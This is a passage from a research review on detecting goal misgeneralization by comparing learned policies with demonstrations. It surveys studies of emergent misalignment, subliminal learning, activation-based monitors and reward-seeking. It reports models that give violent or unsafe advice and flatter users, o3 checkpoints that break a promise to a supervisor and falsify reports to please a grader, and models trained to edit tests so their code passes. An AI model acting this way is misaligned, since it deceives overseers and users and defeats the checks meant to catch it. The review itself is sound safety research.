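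Two networks almost never assign exactly the same probabilities to every action, but these differences may not affect their behavior. A policy that always takes its most probable action will turn left whether the probability of turning left is 0.98 or 0.99. The models that learned the simpler grammar rule made no mistakes on familiar questions, so a test of those answers would have had nothing to detect. A tester who can read the probabilities has a better chance of finding a difference.

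A difference between the policy and its demonstrations doesn't prove that the policy has the wrong goal, because a mouse that seeks the cheese is imperfect too. Suppose the demonstrator takes a needless detour in 1% of familiar mazes, a mouse that seeks the cheese does so in 1.5%, and a mouse that seeks the corner does so in 2%. With 1,000 runs from each source, a standard test of two proportions rejects the hypothesis that the mouse's detour rate matches the demonstrator's about 45% of the time for the corner-seeker and about 17% of the time for the cheese-seeker. A rejection is therefore some evidence of the wrong goal. With 20,000 runs from each source, the test detects imperfections more reliably, but it rejects both mice more than 99% of the time, so a rejection is almost no evidence about which goal the mouse has.

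The size of the difference could still help, but only if the tester knew that corner-seekers usually make more detours than cheese-seekers. The demonstrations don't show this, and the opposite could be true. To find out, the tester would need policies whose behavior in unfamiliar situations is already known. Ordinary variation between training runs can also hide a small effect. In simulations based on medical imaging, Sanchez and colleagues found that if scores vary by about 1% from seed to seed, a difference of about 1% between two methods is unreliable however large the test set. A larger test set measures one trained model more precisely, but it doesn't show how much another run would have differed.

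On average, two of the BERT copies disagreed on 6.9% of the familiar examples, or nearly 700 sentence pairs. Because each copy always gives the same answer to the same sentence pair, a test for exact equality would find a difference between any two copies, even if they handle swapped sentences equally well.

All 100 copies were wrong on the same 526 familiar examples. In some of these, the two sentences shared most of their words but the first didn't imply the second. McCoy and colleagues take this as further evidence that the models had adopted the word-overlap shortcut. Someone who already suspected the shortcut could have found this support for it without using any unfamiliar sentences. But the copy that scored 0% on swapped sentences and the one that scored 66.2% both made these mistakes, so no one could tell from these mistakes which copy relied on the shortcut more.

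## Does behavior on familiar inputs give early warning of behavior elsewhere?

A policy with the wrong goal can pass the test, but a developer also needs to know how often this happens. If policies that misbehave in new situations usually depart from their demonstrations on familiar inputs first, a rejection on those inputs would still be a useful warning. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on language models. Nearly all of them measure how often a model shows a particular trait and do not run a two-sample test, so they provide only indirect evidence about the proposal.

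### Bad advice that spreads

When Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o only on insecure code, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make quick cash. This was the first demonstration of emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, define the effect to exclude mere loss of competence, just as goal misgeneralization excludes capability failures. They compare most of their models with a control trained on the same prompts with harmless answers to isolate the effect.

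Whether emergent misalignment is also goal misgeneralization depends on what the developer wanted. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* describes a developer who wants convincing but wrong medical advice to test medical students. The intended goal is to give bad advice in these exercises and stay truthful otherwise, and a proxy goal is to give bad advice on every subject. Both goals require a bad answer to every medical question in the demonstrations, so δ is zero there.

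### One line for five models

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far such traits spread. They fine-tuned five language models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Qwen and Llama, on answers that showed one of two traits. The models learned to give unsafe advice from answers about either medicine or extreme sports, and they learned sycophancy, or agreeing with users even when they are wrong, from legal or medical answers. The researchers then asked new questions about the training subject and about others, such as cooking, DIY repairs and finance, and used another language model to judge whether each answer showed the trait.

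They repeated the training with many settings. The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, varied by a factor of a million. As a result, some models barely acquired the trait, while others showed it in up to 98% of their answers on the training subject.

For each pair of subjects, the two rates fell approximately on a straight line after a probit transform. This replaces a rate p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard normal curve that has a share p of the area to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 98% becomes about 2. Rates can't exceed 100%, so going from 90% to 98% takes a larger change in the model than going from 50% to 58%. The transform allows for this by turning the first increase into 0.77 and the second into 0.20. The line is

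Φ⁻¹(rate on the other subject) ≈ a + b·Φ⁻¹(rate on the training subject)

where the slope b describes how strongly the trait spreads as the model learns it. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% would become infinite, so Mukherjee and colleagues use (k + 0.5)/(n + 1) for k answers with the trait out of n.

For medical and DIY advice, the slope was between 0.56 and 0.70, depending on how the answers were judged. The table shows what a slope of 0.6 would imply, using an intercept of −0.5 chosen only for illustration.

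| Unsafe answers on medicine | After the transform | Value on the line | Unsafe answers on DIY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | −1.27 | 10% |
| 50% | 0 | −0.50 | 31% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 98% | 2.05 | 0.73 | 77% |

For each pair of subjects, all five models lay close to a single line. That line explained at least 90% of the variation (R² ≥ 0.9) for all ten pairs with unsafe advice and for the four pairs in which models learned sycophancy from legal answers.

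A line usually fits the data used to draw it better than it fits new data, so Mukherjee and colleagues also drew each line from four of the models and used it to predict the fifth. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice. In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the line did worse than guessing the fifth model's average. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from sports to medicine, while the other models had slopes of 0.39 to 0.66. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both traits, but R² can still differ because it compares the error with how much the rates vary.

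The rates depend heavily on the judging criteria. Of about 547,000 answers about medicine and DIY, 25.4% were unsafe by the researchers' own criteria, while only 4.3% were misaligned by those of Betley and colleagues. The linear relationship held under both sets of criteria.

### The closest copies spread the trait furthest

In these experiments, the demonstrations are answers that show the trait. A model that shows the trait more often on the training subject therefore matches its demonstrator more closely, at least in this respect, and it also shows the trait more often elsewhere.

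Suppose a tester collects 256 medical answers from the demonstrator, all unsafe, and 256 from each of two models. The first model gives 251 unsafe answers and the second 128. Comparing the first model with the demonstrator gives a p-value of about 0.06, so it passes at a significance level of 0.05. The second model fails. According to the line in the table, the model that passes would give unsafe DIY advice about 77% of the time, compared with 31% for the model that fails. A test on the full text might also detect differences in style or length, but these may be unrelated to how far the trait spreads.

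Behavior on familiar inputs predicts behavior elsewhere in this case, but a policy that departs from its demonstrations is more likely to behave well elsewhere than one that matches them closely. A tester could use this only if they knew which trait to look for and had already measured it on other subjects in similar models. For most demonstrations, a close match is what the developer wants.

A better demonstrator would remove the problem. In 11 comparisons between models trained on good and bad medical advice, the rates of unsafe answers to medical questions differed by 46 to 98 percentage points. If the bad answers had entered the data by mistake, a comparison with good medical advice would have exposed them using only familiar questions. This wouldn't help the developer who wanted bad advice for medical students, because the model is supposed to give bad answers to those questions.

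The high R² is also partly due to the wide range of rates. Developers normally test models that have learned their task well, so the rates they compare are close together. Other differences between the models then matter more, as they did for the 100 copies of BERT that scored almost the same on familiar sentences but very differently on swapped ones.

### Equal on familiar questions, different elsewhere

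Mukherjee and colleagues also found that the slope depended on which part of the model's stack of text-processing layers they trained. When they trained only the first three layers, the slope from medical to DIY advice was 0.63, and when they trained only the last three, it was 0.37. Training the last three gave a lower slope for all ten pairs of subjects with unsafe advice. Two common ways of restraining training, weight decay and training a small add-on to the network, barely changed the slope.

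One experiment paired runs that trained the first layers with runs that trained the last layers. The runs in each pair had the same settings except for the learning rate, and their rates of unsafe answers on the training subject differed by at most two percentage points. Across 1,450 comparisons on other subjects, training the last layers gave a lower rate of unsafe answers, by a median of 1.95 points. But many of these models had hardly learned to give unsafe answers. In the 376 comparisons where both runs gave unsafe answers on the training subject at least half the time, the median difference was 28 points.

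A test that compares unsafe rates on the training subject would therefore give nearly the same result for two models that behave very differently elsewhere. The models in each pair match only in this rate, so their medical answers may well differ in other ways that a more general test could detect. The tester would still need to know which of those differences are associated with unsafe behavior spreading more widely.

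For sycophancy, it made no difference which layers the researchers trained. The models were about as sycophantic on new subjects as on the training subject, so the rate on familiar inputs was a good guide to the rate elsewhere. A tester who doesn't know which trait to expect can't tell in advance whether that rate will be a good guide.

Performance can even improve on familiar inputs while it gets worse elsewhere. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026), reinforcement learning on one set of prompts raised a model's accuracy on that set, while its accuracy on a second set with the same underlying questions fell to 0%. The researchers conclude that the model could still answer the questions, but that training had made it select one of two policies.

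A single rate can also hide differences in how models behave outside the training subject. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehavior, such as deception and discrimination, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 data sets. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In emergent misalignment, a reader can see that the answers in the training data are bad, but in subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, the data look harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A language model, the teacher, is told to love cats and then continues random sequences of three-digit numbers. The researchers discard any output that contains anything but numbers and separators. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original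 model, the student, on 10,000 of these sequences, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favorite animal, the student says "cat" more often than it did before fine-tuning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect and found that it varies greatly. After learning from the numbers of a teacher that liked Donald Trump, a Qwen student named Trump as its favorite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student. For some animals the preference went down, and one model, Ministral, showed almost no effect.

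A tester could compare the teacher's numbers with those of an ordinary copy of the model. The two distributions must differ, because otherwise students trained on them would turn out the same on average. But the difference may be hard to find. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from control numbers. Its AUC was 0.53, meaning that it gave the teacher's sequence the higher score in 53% of random pairs with one sequence from each source, compared with 50% for guessing. They conclude that the two sources are not meaningfully separable, but a significance test might still detect the difference. With 2,000 held-out sequences from each source, an AUC of 0.53 would be about three standard errors above guessing.

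Part of the difference is how often each number appears. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, which removed any pattern in their order. These sequences kept 40–92% of the effect on the student in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models. A tester who counted how often each number appeared would therefore have a good chance of noticing something unusual about a Pythia teacher, given enough data.

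Rejecting H₀ would show that the teacher isn't the ordinary model, but the tester couldn't tell from the numbers that the difference concerned cats, or whether it was harmless. Even a tester who had learned to recognize the traces of particular traits might identify only a group of related ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often acquire related traits along with the teacher's trait.

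The proposed test would compare the student's numbers with the teacher's, which are its demonstrations. The cat-loving student can pass by producing the right kinds of numbers, and a control student can pass the same way when compared with the numbers it learned from. Tang and colleagues found that training a student for longer can increase the transfer. Longer training should also bring the student's numbers closer to the teacher's, so a better match may accompany a stronger unintended trait, as with unsafe advice.

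What the student learns about animals also depends on training details unrelated to the numbers. Nief and colleagues used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small add-on to the network whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Students of a wolf-loving teacher mentioned wolves in 1% of answers at rank 2, 50% at rank 32 and 10% at rank 512, compared with 9% before training. When the researchers removed the standard instruction that had preceded every training example, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 13% of answers. A developer who asked about animals without that instruction would have seen little sign of the preference.

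Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappears when all the weights are trained, and they regard it as an artifact of LoRA. Tang and colleagues observed it under full training, but in a much smaller model and with a different training algorithm. It remains unclear how common subliminal learning is in practice.

### Signals from inside the network

A developer can also look for warnings inside the policy. In 2024, Trinh and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent mostly asked for help after missing the coin, so they trained an anomaly detector on familiar observations, hoping it would flag a coin in the wrong place. The best version, which used the agent's internal features, helped about as much as asking the expert at random moments, and its requests were unrelated to the coin's appearance.

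To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two helpers directly on levels with moved coins to decide when the agent should ask for help. The helper given the game image requested help in 11.4% of steps when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The helper given only the agent's internal features requested help less often when a coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly near ledges. The second helper still improved the agent's play because many coins lay on ledges, but it apparently had no information about the coin.

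Later work on language models has been more successful. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* measures seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking, through the network's activations, the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. For each trait, the researchers found the direction in which activations move when an instruction encourages the trait. At each checkpoint, they measured how far training had shifted the model in these seven directions. A regression model fitted to earlier runs used these shifts to predict the rate of misaligned answers and raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

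On 468 checkpoints from three new data sets, this monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. Training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts its training examples, missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 16% of the safe ones. It is the closest thing in the study to a comparison with demonstrations, though it is much cruder than a two-sample test on held-out data.

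The results may be better partly because a pretrained language model already represents ideas such as honesty, while the CoinRun agent never needed to represent a coin. The monitor also had examples of earlier runs that went wrong, and it did badly when the new model was too different from them. The same type of monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied without adjustment to a larger Qwen model. Refitting it on runs of that model reduced the misses to 16%.

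### Does the alarm come first?

In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor usually detected misalignment without predicting it. Its first alarm came before the rate of misaligned answers crossed the threshold in 4 runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. On average, the alarm was less than one training step early. The researchers therefore recommend the monitor as a lightweight way to decide when to run a fuller evaluation.

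A test that compares a model with its demonstrations may stop rejecting the model at about the time misalignment begins. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, misalignment typically appeared only after models had learned most of the insecure-code task. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment up to step 8 of 40, and then its answers on other subjects deteriorated sharply. A test against held-out examples of insecure code would reject the partly trained model during the first few steps, then come closer to passing it as the model learned the task.

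In models trained on reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after an average of 39% of the learning. The test would probably still reject the model at that point, but it would also reject a half-trained model that would turn out well.

The code results seem to conflict with those of Mukherjee and colleagues, who found that a trait spreads steadily as a model learns it. In the code experiments, the average correlation between progress on the task and misalignment on other subjects was only 0.07. The choice of subject may explain the difference, because bad medical advice resembles the questions about harm that researchers use to measure misalignment, while insecure code does not. Truthfulness, which may be closer to the code task, had an average correlation of 0.62 with progress.

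Some warnings come before training starts. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses the training data and the original model to predict whether a particular kind of misalignment will emerge. One of its four signals estimates how strongly the data push the model toward any kind of misbehavior. This signal correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds of misalignment that emerged after fine-tuning. In mazes, Brown and Young predict which objects an agent will prefer from the sequence of objects it learned to find, by simulating how a few hidden preferences change during training. Both approaches use the causes of a policy's behavior instead of its behavior on familiar inputs.

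A developer could also choose a kind of policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies as decision trees and uses goal misgeneralization as an example of what reading them can reveal. The example is a small grid world where the goal is always in the same corner during training. No equally readable form exists for large language models.

### The missing experiment

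No study appears to have tested the whole proposal. Such a study would save checkpoints throughout training and use a valid two-sample test to compare each one with held-out demonstrations on familiar inputs. At the same checkpoints, it would measure which goal the policy pursues on distinguishing inputs. It would then check whether the test's first rejection after the policy has learned its task comes before the policy starts to pursue the wrong goal.

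*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) comes close to the first half of this design. The researchers trained four kinds of imitation policy on a low-cost robot arm and scored 700 intermediate checkpoints on held-out demonstrations, recording each checkpoint's loss and the average difference between its actions and the demonstrated ones. They calculated uncertainty across whole episodes rather than single frames. But the study compares these scores with task success, and low success could reflect a capability failure rather than a misgeneralized goal. The scores also average errors rather than test whether two distributions are the same.

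Evidence about whether a warning precedes misalignment comes only from studies of signals other than behavior on familiar inputs. The trait-space experiments record when an alarm occurs relative to the onset of misalignment, but the alarm is based on activations. Mukherjee and colleagues measure behavior on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs in the same models, but they compare rates of a known trait across training runs, not the order of events within a run.

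CoinRun would be a convenient place to combine the two. An agent trained on levels with moved coins could supply the demonstrations, as such an agent supplied the expert's help for Trinh and colleagues, and researchers already know how to check whether a policy pursues the coin. They would need to train many imitation policies, including some on demonstrations with enough moved coins to teach the right goal. These would be needed for comparison, because a test that rejects every policy with the wrong goal early might reject the good policies just as early.

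## Which inputs should be tested, and what is the reference there?

Testing a policy on familiar inputs gives a weak warning because the intended goal and an unintended one lead to the same action on most of them. A tester can use unfamiliar inputs, but the demonstrations contain the expert's actions only in the recorded situations. For other situations, the tester needs a reference, meaning another source for what the expert would have done. The tester therefore has to choose the inputs and the reference together.

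Suppose a mouse always runs to the corner. The cheese is away from the corner in 1% of familiar mazes and in 20% of the mazes it will meet after deployment. The table compares five ways of choosing inputs to test this mouse.

| Inputs | Distinguishing share | Number needed for a 95% chance of at least one distinguishing input | Possible references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | 1% | 299 | The recorded actions |
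| The policy's own journeys in familiar mazes | 1% | 299 | New labels from the expert |
| Deployment logs | 20% | 14 | New labels, an earlier model or a judge |
| Mazes with the cheese moved | 100% | 1 | New demonstrations or a calculated best route |
| Mazes found by searching for disagreement | Depends on the search | Depends on the search | A stand-in during the search, then the expert |

### Demonstrations and the policy's own journeys

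Held-out demonstrations need no further work from the expert, and they show exactly the behavior that the policy was meant to copy. But they are biased because they include only situations the expert reached. If a policy makes a mistake with probability ε in each of those situations, it would make Tε mistakes on average over T steps through them. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) shows that the expected number can be as high as T²ε when the policy acts on its own, because one mistake can take it somewhere the expert never went, where it makes more mistakes. With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 10 mistakes instead of 0.1.

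In one experiment, policies learned to play Super Mario Bros. from an expert that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. A policy trained only on the expert's games often ended up right against an obstacle and got stuck there. More demonstrations didn't help, because the expert was never in that position. A test on held-out demonstrations would miss the problem for the same reason.

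Ross and colleagues' solution is DAgger (dataset aggregation), an algorithm that runs the policy, records the situations the policy reaches, and has the expert label each one with the action to take. It then retrains the policy on all the data collected so far and repeats. In a racing game with a human expert, a policy trained only on the expert's laps kept falling off the track however many laps it learned from. With DAgger, the policy stopped falling off after 15 rounds.

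A tester can collect labels in the same way without retraining the policy. This gives a stronger guarantee than testing in the expert's situations. Ross and colleagues show that the policy's total extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where ε is the rate at which the policy disagrees with the expert in situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that any single mistake can add to the cost when the expert takes over afterwards.

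But this mainly exposes small errors that build up over a journey. The mouse's journeys look like the demonstrator's when the cheese is in the corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse ends up sitting in the empty corner, and at every step the expert would tell it to leave. Those disagreements all come from one journey, so they count as one observation, and only 1% of journeys include them.

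New labels have biases too. The Mario expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, while the policies saw only features of the image. If the program jumps because of something not visible on the screen, even the best imitator will differ from it. A human labeling recorded images may choose different steering than they would while driving. The tester can check this by asking the human to label some recordings of their own drives and comparing the labels with how they steered at the time.

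*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an arrangement that takes less human effort, in which a human gives a demonstration only when the agent does something surprisingly bad. These demonstrations work for teaching, but they can't serve as a test sample because they come only from tasks where the agent and the human disagree. A test using them would reject H₀ even if disagreements were extremely rare.

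### Deployment logs

Deployment logs contain the inputs that matter in their true proportions, but a warning based on them is early only if the logs come from a limited trial or from an earlier model, as in the simulations by Williams and colleagues at OpenAI.

An earlier model is a convenient reference because the tester can run it many times on the same input. But if the earlier mouse learned from the same demonstrations, it probably runs to the corner too, so a new mouse that also runs there will pass and one that had learned to seek the cheese would fail. The comparison detects changes between versions, whether they are for better or worse. In logged conversations, the earlier model's replies also influenced what users wrote next, so the new model might never have received some of the later messages.

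The tester can instead write down a standard, such as "the mouse must reach the cheese," and ask a person or a language model to judge whether each action meets it. This works in situations that no expert has visited, but the result depends on the wording and the judge. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, asked GPT-5.4 to score how evil other models' answers were, and scored 200 of the answers themselves. The two sets of scores had a correlation of about 0.6, which they consider reliable enough for their purposes, but scores for individual answers can still differ considerably.

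A judge's mistakes do less harm if the judge grades both the policy's and the expert's actions without knowing which is which. If H₀ is true, both sets of grades have the same distribution, so the mistakes don't cause extra false alarms, but they do reduce power. Suppose the expert meets the standard 80% of the time and the policy 50% of the time. A judge who is wrong in 10% of cases would report 74% and 50%, and the tester would need about 1.7 times more data to detect the difference than with a perfect judge. If the same judge graded only the policy, a perfect policy would appear to fail 10% of the time, and the tester would have no expert grades to compare that with.

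### Moving one feature

Moving the cheese makes every maze distinguishing, so one run may be enough if the mouse and the demonstrator are both consistent. But the tester has to guess which feature to move, and anything that moves with it remains a possible goal. If the cheese lies on a dish and the tester moves both, a mouse that seeks the dish will pass. A tester who doesn't suspect any particular feature could move ten features, one at a time, and run a test for each. This raises the number of false alarms, as repeated tests at checkpoints do. Using a significance level of 0.005 for each test corrects for this but reduces power.

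The demonstrator can run the altered mazes to provide a reference. If the intended goal is simple enough, a program can calculate the best route instead. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* for GPT-OSS-20B, a language model that they asked to navigate grid mazes written as text. Some mazes had a key but no door to open with it. The model reached its goal in 98.9% of these runs but picked up the useless key in 17%, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

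A calculated reference is hard to apply when several moves are equally good. In another maze, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model took the key in 67.3% of runs. If the tester accepts any shortest route as correct, this preference doesn't affect the score. The model made a slightly larger share of correct moves with the key present (76.0%) than in an identical maze without it (74.3%). But if the tester requires the policy to choose evenly between equally good moves, as Arghal and colleagues do when they compare action probabilities, a demonstrator who habitually turns left would fail.

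Another kind of reference is the policy's own behavior when only one feature is different, as in the identical maze without the key. This comparison requires no expert, but it shows only whether the feature affects the policy. Someone still has to decide whether it would have affected the expert.

### Choosing mazes that separate rival goals

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out that even perfect information about optimal behavior doesn't identify the reward. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish a harmless kind of ambiguity from the kind that matters here. Doubling every reward, or adding the same amount to each, never changes what an agent does, so there is no need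 to tell such reward functions apart. Other reward functions lead to the same behavior in one environment but different behavior in another, and an observer can distinguish these by choosing new environments.

In their example, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest route to a square x. This could be because only x is rewarding, or because another square, y, has a smaller reward and lies on some of the shortest routes. Moving the walls shows which explanation is right. In one new maze, the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11. If a reward loses 20% of its value with each step of delay, as in their experiments, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, as much as x.

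Amin and Singh turn this into a procedure. The observer keeps track of every reward function that fits the behavior so far. For each available environment, the observer works out how many of these functions the agent's behavior would rule out in the least informative case, then chooses the environment where this number is largest. Amin and Singh prove that this procedure needs at most a logarithmic factor more environments than the best possible plan. If the observer can change the environment in any way, the number of environments needed to find the rewards of d states to within ε grows only as log(d/ε).

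Suppose that cheese, a dish, a lamp and the corner have always been in the same place, and that the mouse may be seeking any one of them. The best first maze is a junction with two of them on each side, such as the cheese and the dish on the left and the lamp and the corner on the right. Whichever way the mouse goes, two possible goals remain, and a second maze can separate those. A split of one and three might leave three. Ten well-chosen mazes could pick out one goal from 1,024. If the mouse takes a wrong turn 5% of the time, the tester can run it five times in each maze and go by the majority, which will be wrong about 0.1% of the time.

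The reference here is the tester's own calculation of what each goal requires, so its bias comes from which goals the tester lists. Suppose the mouse just follows the left wall. It goes left in the first maze, which leaves the cheese and the dish as possible goals. If the second maze has the cheese on the left, the mouse goes left again, and the tester wrongly concludes that its goal is the cheese. Running mirror images of both mazes would reveal the mistake.

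Amin and Singh avoid listing goals by letting each square of the maze have any reward. But a mouse that seeks the dish wherever it is doesn't have a fixed reward for each square, so this method could also infer the wrong goal for it. Arghal and colleagues list further assumptions. The agent must see the whole environment, act optimally and generalize perfectly to new environments, which they think language models are unlikely to do. If an agent gets lost in an unusual maze, the method will wrongly infer a preference from its errors.

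### When the rival goal is to please the grader

Moving an object can't separate some goals. In reinforcement learning, an automated process called a grader can score a language model's outputs. The model may learn to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward, rather than what its developers or users want. The two goals lead to the same behavior as long as the model predicts that the grader will reward what the developers want.

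Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore changed the model's beliefs instead of its inputs. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, from a fictional world in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents describe what the grader and the users want but never how a model behaves, so the model can't simply imitate an example. Both copies then get the same coding tasks. If f is one of the two styles, the result is the gap

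R(grader wants f, users don't) − R(users want f, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model uses style f. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. Each copy serves as the reference for the other, so no expert is needed. The researchers had first tried changing beliefs about only one party at a time, but the models tended to infer that the other parties wanted the same thing.

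To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, it found that the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. They attributed this to that version's weak training.

The next experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. When neither party was the grader, the gap between the two changed much less. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints were just better at learning from the documents.

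In another experiment, the documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 runs per condition.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
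|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

A standard two-sample test would reject equality even for the early checkpoint, with a p-value of about 0.00003, but the size of the gap changed during training. Højmark and colleagues found the same pattern when the model had to decide whether to falsify a report.

They also tested models whose training by Redwood Research, a safety research group, had taught them to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. For one feature of coding style, the average gap in favor of the grader was 86 percentage points for a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, the gap was 15 points for the cheating version and 2 for the original.

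The method assumes that the documents change only the intended beliefs. The researchers had to revise the documents and the training extensively before the method worked reliably, so if the method finds no gap in a new model, the documents may have failed to change the model's beliefs. The evidence that this tendency grows during training comes from a single run. The method also compares only parties the tester has named, and a model might be following something else.

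### How far from the training data?

A tester might expect to find the worst behavior far from the demonstrations. For emergent misalignment, Li, Dai and colleagues found the opposite. They fine-tuned language models on insecure code or on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports, in 12 combinations of model and data set. They then gave each model 822 prompts from real users and had GPT-5.4 score how evil the answers were. For each prompt s, they calculated a distance from the training data,

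1 − cos(h(s), h̄)

where h(s) is a list of activations from the middle of the original model's network and h̄ is the average of these activations over the training prompts. Prompts closer to the training data got more evil answers. The average Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and is −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other, was −0.73. For the original models, it was only −0.07.

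The figure of −0.73 overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt. The researchers put prompts at similar distances into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages, which removes much of the random variation. They also reported the result from the best layer of each network, although many other layers gave similar results. For the three kinds of bad advice, open-ended prompts tended to be closer to the training data, so some of the effect may come from the freedom these prompts allow.

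These results suggest starting just outside the subject of the demonstrations. A developer who wants a model to give bad medical advice only in exercises for students could test it on nutrition or pet care before translation. The format of the inputs also matters. When Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad advice as computer code before training, the rate of misaligned answers to ordinary questions fell by about half on average. A model trained on code should therefore also be tested on new questions about code.

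Testing only nearby inputs would be risky. The result concerns harmful behavior that was already in the training data, and a proxy goal may call for different actions only in distant situations. Distance also doesn't determine which nearby inputs are distinguishing. For example, a CoinRun level with the coin moved looks almost the same as one with the coin in its usual place. A reasonable compromise is to divide inputs into bands by distance, sample more from the nearer bands but some from each, and test the bands separately. Choosing inputs this way doesn't cause extra false alarms within a band, because the distance doesn't depend on how the policy or the expert acts in the test.

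### Searching for disagreement

Choosing inputs by looking at the actions causes false alarms. Suppose the demonstrator and the policy each go left or right with equal probability, and the tester runs both five times in each of 1,000 mazes. There is an 86% chance that in at least one maze, all five of the demonstrator's runs go one way and all five of the policy's go the other. A permutation test on that maze alone gives a p-value of 0.008, even though the two policies are identical. The p-value is invalid because it ignores the other 999 mazes the tester could have picked.

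Searching with one set of runs and testing with another solves this problem. The tester picks the most suspicious maze, runs both policies there five more times, and calculates the p-value from the new runs only. If the policies are identical, the new runs will split this unevenly only once in 512 attempts. Multiplying the original p-value by the number of mazes would also be valid, but the smallest p-value that five runs per policy can give is 0.008, and 0.008 × 1,000 is 8, so no result could be significant. A valid result applies only to the chosen maze and doesn't show how common such mazes are.

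An expert can't run thousands of mazes, so the search usually needs a stand-in for the expert. One option is a second policy trained on the same demonstrations. Where the two policies disagree, the demonstrations probably didn't settle what to do, so those mazes are worth showing to the expert. But if both policies learned to run to the corner, they will agree even in mazes where that is wrong, and the comparison will miss the error. Regret-based training also searches for revealing levels, but it uses a reward instead of a stand-in.

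### Spending a limited number of labels

The tester can also search and test at the same time, as long as each prediction is made before the answer is known. *Active Sequential Two-Sample Testing* (Li, Kadambi and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test for data where observations are cheap but finding out which of two groups they belong to is expensive. In its medical example, the observations are scores on memory and thinking tests, and the groups are patients with high and low levels of amyloid, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease. Finding a patient's group requires a brain scan.

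The test begins by labeling a few random observations and training a classifier on them. It then requests the label of an observation whose group the classifier is most confident about, updates the classifier, and repeats. After n labels, the statistic is

w = ∏ᵢ P̂(zᵢ) / Qᵢ(zᵢ|sᵢ)

where zᵢ is the group of observation sᵢ, P̂ is the overall share of that group among the labels so far, and Qᵢ is the probability that the classifier gave it before seeing the label. If the classifier does better than guessing from the overall shares, w shrinks, and the tester rejects H₀ when w reaches 0.05. If H₀ is true, an observation contains no information about its group, so no way of choosing observations can give the classifier an advantage. Ville's inequality then keeps the false alarm rate at or below 5%, as in the betting test, however often the tester checks.

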